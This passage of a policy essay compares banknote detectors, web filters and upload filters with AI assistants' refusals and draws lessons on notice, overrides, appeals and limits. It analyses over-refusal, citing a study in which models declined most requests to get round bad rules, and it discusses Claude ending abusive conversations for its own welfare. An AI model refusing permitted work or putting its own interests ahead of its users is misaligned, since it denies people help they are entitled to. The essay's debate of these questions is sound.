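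*Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (Cheng, 2006) calls the usual method, punishing offenders, "fiat" and prevention "structure". Cheng imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets, and nosy neighbours keep stealing them. Raising the penalty would do little, because the police can watch only a few baskets. Replacing the baskets with steel boxes stops nearly everyone. A thief with a welding torch can still get in, but the police have far fewer thieves to catch.

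Some structural measures, such as surveillance cameras and the tracking dots on colour printouts, only make offenders easier to catch, while the steel box and the banknote detector make the offence itself difficult. Cheng thinks such measures are fairer than a law that most people break, because such a law lets the police choose whom to punish. They are also easier to run, since a government has to supervise a few companies instead of millions of people.

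Rich (2013) points out in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* that preventing a crime spares the victim, leaves the police and courts with one case fewer, and keeps the would-be offender out of prison, which at the time cost a little under $24,000 a year per prisoner. Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for a measure that means people "can't" do something, rather than that they "shouldn't", as under an ordinary law.

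The main argument against prevention is that a machine applies its rule even where a person would make an exception. Rich mentions a driver who breaks the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital. The police would probably let him go, but a car that couldn't speed would get there late. The manufacturer could add an emergency button, but other drivers would press it when they were merely in a hurry.

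Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, calls the method "preemption" and worries that it makes mistakes harder to escape. In one of his examples, a US-funded service that helped Iranians get round censorship also tried to keep out pornography. It blocked every site with "ass" in its address, including the State Department's site for American embassies. Preemption also takes a decision away from the people it should protect. Some media companies hadn't yet decided whether clips of their programmes on YouTube were theft or free advertising, and they could wait because YouTube didn't then have to remove a clip until the owner complained.

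Making an offence impossible can even stop people from challenging a bad law. The US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage in 1967, after Mildred and Richard Loving broke it and contested their convictions. They could not have brought that challenge if the ban had been impossible to break. Rich adds that when a machine removes an option, people may not notice, or may not know that the government is responsible.

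Rosenthal (2011), in *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)*, applies the debate to digital devices. In one of his examples, Apple removed sexually suggestive apps from customers' iPhones in 2010 on its own initiative. According to Rich, Rosenthal's two main objections are "overenforcement" and "stasis", the second of which means roughly that the law stops developing.

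Rich's definition covers only restrictions that a government imposes, so his arguments apply more directly to the 3D printer laws than to an AI company's own rules. If one assistant refuses a request, the user can try another, and the refusal doesn't change what the law allows. But the user can't challenge the company's rule in court the way library users challenged the law on web filters.

Both critics accept prevention in some cases. Zittrain accepts that it would be ideal to completely eliminate leaked medical records, child abuse images and nuclear weapon designs. In an op-ed quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich accepts prevention for strict-liability crimes, where the offender's intentions don't matter. For most other offences he thinks "the threat to individual freedom is too great".

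A car that accurately measures a driver's blood alcohol has all the information it needs to decide whether he may drive, but a copier that detects a banknote has no information about whether anyone plans to spend the copy. Many of the requests that AI assistants find difficult, such as the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods, also depend on intentions.

In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig argue, against more recent theorists, that software isn't replacing law and that the practical challenge is to balance different ways of guiding behaviour. For an AI company, this means deciding what to prevent through refusals and what to leave to the courts and the police. Six possible lessons from the older tools are to choose a narrow target, tell users when something is blocked, let them override the block, let them appeal, limit what the tool can block later, and block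 only clear cases.

### A narrow target

The banknote detector makes few mistakes because it looks for a mark deliberately printed on banknotes, and dangerous questions have no such mark. Schneier's objection to the 3D printer laws, about restricting general-purpose computers, applies even more strongly to limits on a program that can write, translate and code.

A company can still choose a narrow subject to refuse, as Anthropic does with its short list of things Claude must never do. But a narrow subject isn't always easy to recognise. Requests to undress a real person in a photograph are fairly easy to spot, which made Grok's failure to refuse them hard to excuse. Requests for help with biological weapons are also narrow, but they can look almost identical to requests from people who develop vaccines. So the lesson carries over only when the request itself contains enough information to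 show that it falls within the refused subject.

Unlike a detector, an AI assistant composes the content itself, so it can often change what it produces instead of refusing.

### A $20 bill for a worksheet

Suppose a teacher wants a picture of a $20 bill, three inches wide, for a one-sided worksheet about giving change. A real bill is just over six inches wide, so the picture would be about half size. US rules allow this, as long as she deletes the files afterwards.

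She first puts a bill on a colour copier and sets the size to 50%. The copier detects the pattern of circles on the bill and stops. Choosing a lawful size probably doesn't help her, since the circles alone can trigger the block.

Next she scans the bill and tries to open the file in Photoshop, which refuses and refers her to the central banks' website. From there she can learn the rules and look for an official image. This takes longer than copying the bill, but she ends up with an accurate understanding of the rules.

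Then she asks an image model for "a $20 bill for a second-grade maths worksheet". The model has no original to inspect, so it has to rely on her words. It could draw a simplified bill with a large "20", a cartoon face and the word "sample". The children could use this just as well, and nobody could spend it, so the model doesn't have to establish whether she is really a teacher.

The image model could do better here than both older tools. It should be more careful if she asks for an exact copy of both sides, because a worksheet doesn't need one and the model can't control how large anyone prints the file. A realistic picture might also get past Photoshop's detector, which seems to look for a hidden watermark that a newly drawn bill might not contain. If so, an image model that drew whatever people asked for would give them a way around the older block.

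### Open notice

Photoshop told users that it had detected a banknote, but Google left out autocomplete suggestions about the attempt on Donald Trump's life without telling users. People accused Google of political bias partly because they had to guess the reason. An assistant can easily avoid this by adding a sentence to its reply to say that it has declined. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies as finding that people generally prefer refusals that include explanations and alternatives over refusals that include neither.

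The one good argument for silence is that a notice helps people who are trying to get round the block. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works, while someone who gets a subtly weakened answer may not realise there is a block. That would be a real obstacle for a person planning an attack.

But a chemist might also get the same weakened answer and rely on it in her laboratory, which would be more dangerous than getting no answer. The company can avoid most of this problem by having the assistant say that it left something out without specifying what. If the assistant says "I've left out the technical details", an honest user knows to look elsewhere and an attacker gets little help.

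The source of the notice also matters. When a separate filter stops a request, the assistant may not have accurate information about the reason and can invent one. When Meta's assistant declined to discuss the shooting, the reason it gave didn't fit its other answers. A short fixed message from the filter, naming the subject that triggered it, would be less friendly but more reliable. With that change, this lesson carries over to assistants almost completely.

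### An override, and a question about a virus

In the 2003 library case, the government's lawyer promised that adults could have the web filter switched off without giving a reason. This was reasonable because the librarian could usually see that the person was an adult, and an adult who looked at the wrong website did little harm to anyone else.

An assistant usually can't tell who is asking, but for many requests this doesn't matter. If a novelist wants a more violent scene than the assistant writes by default, her saying so is enough, because even if she isn't a novelist, the result is just a violent scene. Germany's copyright law similarly accepts an uploader's claim that a clip is lawful, at least until the film company objects.

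Suppose someone who says she works on vaccines asks how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people a year ask for this kind of help and ten of them hope to start an outbreak. If the assistant refuses everyone, it stops all ten but also turns away 99,990 people with honest reasons. Only one refusal in 10,000 stops somebody dangerous, a rate that would be terrible for a library's web filter.

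The refusals could still be justified. If the answer raised each attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, answering everyone would cause an expected 10 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. If it raised the chance by only one in a million, the expected toll would be one death a year, and refusing might well cause more deaths by delaying medical research. So the decision depends heavily on how much the answer would help an attacker, which is very hard to measure.

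If the company does decide to block such questions, letting users override the block with an unverified claim would defeat it. All ten attackers would say that they worked on vaccines. The block would stop none of them and would only make honest users type an extra sentence. Rich's emergency button has the same problem, but far more is at stake here than a speeding car.

An assistant can ask about the user's purpose, which a copier can't do. That helps when the answer shows what the person needs. A student revising for an exam, for example, can get a general explanation of how viruses spread and probably doesn't need the dangerous details. But questions don't help much with someone who insists on those details, because an attacker can prepare a convincing story and the assistant has only the user's text to go on.

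The override therefore has to depend on something outside the conversation. Under New York's printer law, a licensed gunsmith can buy an unblocked printer after the attorney general has checked the licences. An AI company could similarly check a laboratory's identity and purpose, then lift the block on its account. This would be much slower than asking a librarian, but a company could approve laboratories in advance to avoid delays during an epidemic. It would work worst for independent researchers and scientists at institutions the company had never heard of. A dishonest employee of an approved laboratory could also misuse the access.

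### An appeal

YouTube uploaders can dispute a copyright claim and then appeal, although the claimant decides both times. An appeal is worth having when a decision lasts and somebody can reverse it. Most refusals by an assistant don't last, because the user can rephrase the question in a few seconds or ask a different assistant. Few people would wait a week for a company to review a refused request for a recipe or a joke.

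Appeals matter much more when the company closes an account or reports the user to the police. Mark, the father who photographed his son for a doctor, never got his Google account back, even after the police cleared him. Someone who keeps years of work in an AI assistant account could suffer a similar loss. The lesson about appeals carries over fully in these cases. The reviewer should be able to consider evidence from outside the account, such as Mark's police report.

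Appeals also reveal bad rules, as the Lovings' case did. If users rephrase their questions instead of appealing, the company may never learn that its rule was wrong. It needs another way to find out, such as a button for reporting bad refusals or regular checks on a sample of refused requests. After Benjamin Edelman published his list of wrongful blocks, Cyber Patrol corrected most of its own blocks on the list without needing thousands of separate appeals. For an assistant, correcting a rule for everyone will usually do more good than reconsidering one reply.

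A small number of reports doesn't prove that the company's refusals are accurate, because users who were wrongly refused may not report it. YouTube's dispute figures have the same weakness, and an assistant's users have even less reason to complain formally. But to check refused requests, employees would have to read conversations that people expected to be private.

### Limits on extension

Adobe couldn't easily have used Photoshop's banknote detector to find other pictures, because the detector responds only to a mark deliberately added to banknotes. Apple's planned photo scan, by contrast, could have searched for any picture on a list.

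An assistant is much more like Apple's system. A company can add a forbidden subject by changing an instruction or retraining a classifier, and customers get the new version automatically. Zittrain calls products that their makers can alter after the sale "tethered appliances". In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of boxes already in customers' homes, though the order was on hold while the company appealed. An assistant that runs on its maker's own computers is even easier to change, because the maker doesn't have to update a device in the customer's home.

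Governments can also use this control. Zittrain reports that Skype's partner in China agreed to censor words such as "Dalai Lama" in text messages. He warns that technology that makes enforcement easy in a free country will make it just as easy in an unfree one. A company that builds an excellent filter for weapons questions has also built much of what it would need to filter political questions.

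So the condition behind this lesson doesn't hold, and a company has to replace the technical limit with a promise that outsiders can check. It can publish its list of forbidden subjects, date every change, and let researchers put the same questions to successive versions. These steps wouldn't stop a determined government, but they would make an extension easier to notice, and Zittrain thinks public objections have always been an important check on the abuse of surveillance.

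But the company's control also lets it correct mistaken refusals. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter about two months after releasing the model. An office copier that wrongly rejects cheques will probably keep rejecting them until somebody replaces it.

### Blocking only clear cases

In the Polish case, the EU's highest court held that a platform doesn't have to block an upload if finding it unlawful would require the platform to make its own legal assessment. Doubtful uploads can go online, and the copyright owner can complain. This is sensible because a court can still order the platform to remove a video or make somebody pay for the damage.

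Two differences make the rule harder to apply to an assistant. A platform publishes other people's work, but an assistant writes the answer itself, which is why the Munich court treated Google's AI overviews as Google's own content. A company may therefore want its assistant to decline to write a doubtful accusation against a named person, even if YouTube could leave the same accusation online. A refusal also restricts the user less than an upload filter does, because the user can still write the paragraph themselves but can't publish a blocked video on that site.

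An assistant should be better at doubtful cases than an upload filter, which can't recognise a parody by matching fingerprints. A language model can often tell a critic's quotation from a pirated chapter, so the court's worry that filters can't distinguish lawful from unlawful material is less serious for assistants, though they still make such mistakes.

The best test is probably whether anyone can put things right afterwards. Suppose a tenant asks how to get round a rule about balcony plants that seems absurd. If the assistant helps and the rule turns out to be reasonable, the landlord can complain and the tenant can move the plants, so the assistant can help despite its doubts. Nobody can undo an epidemic, so with the virus question, doubt is a reason to refuse.

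Assistants don't currently seem to follow this test. The models that Pattison and colleagues tested declined most requests for help getting round a rule that was bad or that the user had a compelling reason to break, such as urgency or conscience. This is the problem of lost exceptions that Rich and Zittrain described, although an assistant can at least understand the user's reasons.

Training AI assistants to make more exceptions has its own dangers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems could magnify the biases in existing law, but also that letting them choose which laws to follow carries many risks. It discusses one possible response, which is to rely on universal human rights where a country's law violates them. That might help a journalist under a dictatorship but would do little for the tenant with the plants. In his case, the assistant only has to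 consider how much harm its help could do, and leave the argument about the rule to him and his landlord.

### Objections to reasoning from precedent

Anyone who picks half a dozen old tools can choose ones that support a favourite conclusion, and other tools would have supported a different one. For example, in the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented driving without a fastened seat belt. The device had a narrow target, was obvious to drivers and didn't require judging anyone's intentions, but the public was still furious. Some people complained about "Big Brotherism", and Congress banned the requirement.

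Copy protection has a poor record too. Zittrain wrote in 2008 that most systems had failed because users cracked them or customers rejected them. Apple's protection for songs bought on iTunes was one of the few to last, and it let people keep each song on five devices at once. It was either easy to get round or never restricted what most customers wanted to do.

These cases mostly show what the lessons leave out. Every driver had to deal with the seat-belt device on every trip, whereas most Photoshop users never open a picture of a banknote. People will hate even an accurate, open and easily understood refusal if it interrupts them every day. This matters for assistants because some people use them for hours at a time. A few old tools can't prove how the public will react to a new one, but failures like these help identify which features of the successful tools mattered.

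A tool may also survive because people have given up, not because they approve of it. YouTube's creators had nowhere else to go, and Adobe's main competitors blocked banknotes too. Photoshop's long record therefore isn't good evidence that users approve of the block. It is still evidence that the block's drawbacks were tolerable, which is useful to a company deciding what to refuse. AI companies can also collect better evidence than Adobe did, since their customers can choose among several assistants and switch when one refuses too much.

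The hardest objection concerns restrictions that nobody notices. Cheng, who favours prevention, concedes that it often works without the knowledge of the people it restricts, so years without complaints about a secret detector are very weak evidence. The fairest response is to consider only what happened after people found out. Photoshop's block passed that test because it survived after January 2004, when any customer could learn about it, while Fable's hidden limits failed it within a day. Tools that nobody has discovered can't be compared, so the precedents probably make silent suppression look rarer than it is.

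### Ending a conversation for the model's sake

A copier rejects banknotes to protect the currency, and its own welfare isn't a consideration. But in August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, citing the models' own welfare as a reason.

Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. But in tests before the release, the model had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and what looked like distress when users kept demanding them. Anthropic therefore wanted to take easy precautions in case the model's welfare does matter. Claude was to end a conversation only as a last resort, and not when someone might be in immediate danger. The user could start a new one immediately.

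Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued the same month that work on model welfare is premature and dangerous. He sees no good evidence that today's AI systems are conscious. He thinks treating them as though they might be will encourage the belief that they are, deepen unhealthy attachments to chatbots and start campaigns for AI rights.

Anthropic's argument doesn't require Claude to be conscious, because even a small chance that the model can suffer might justify a precaution that barely inconveniences users. Suleyman objects mostly to the effect on the public of hearing a company talk this way. Anthropic could avoid much of that effect by ending abusive conversations without giving the reason, or by calling it a rule about good manners. But then it would be hiding its real reason from its users, which is what made people so angry with Adobe in 2004.
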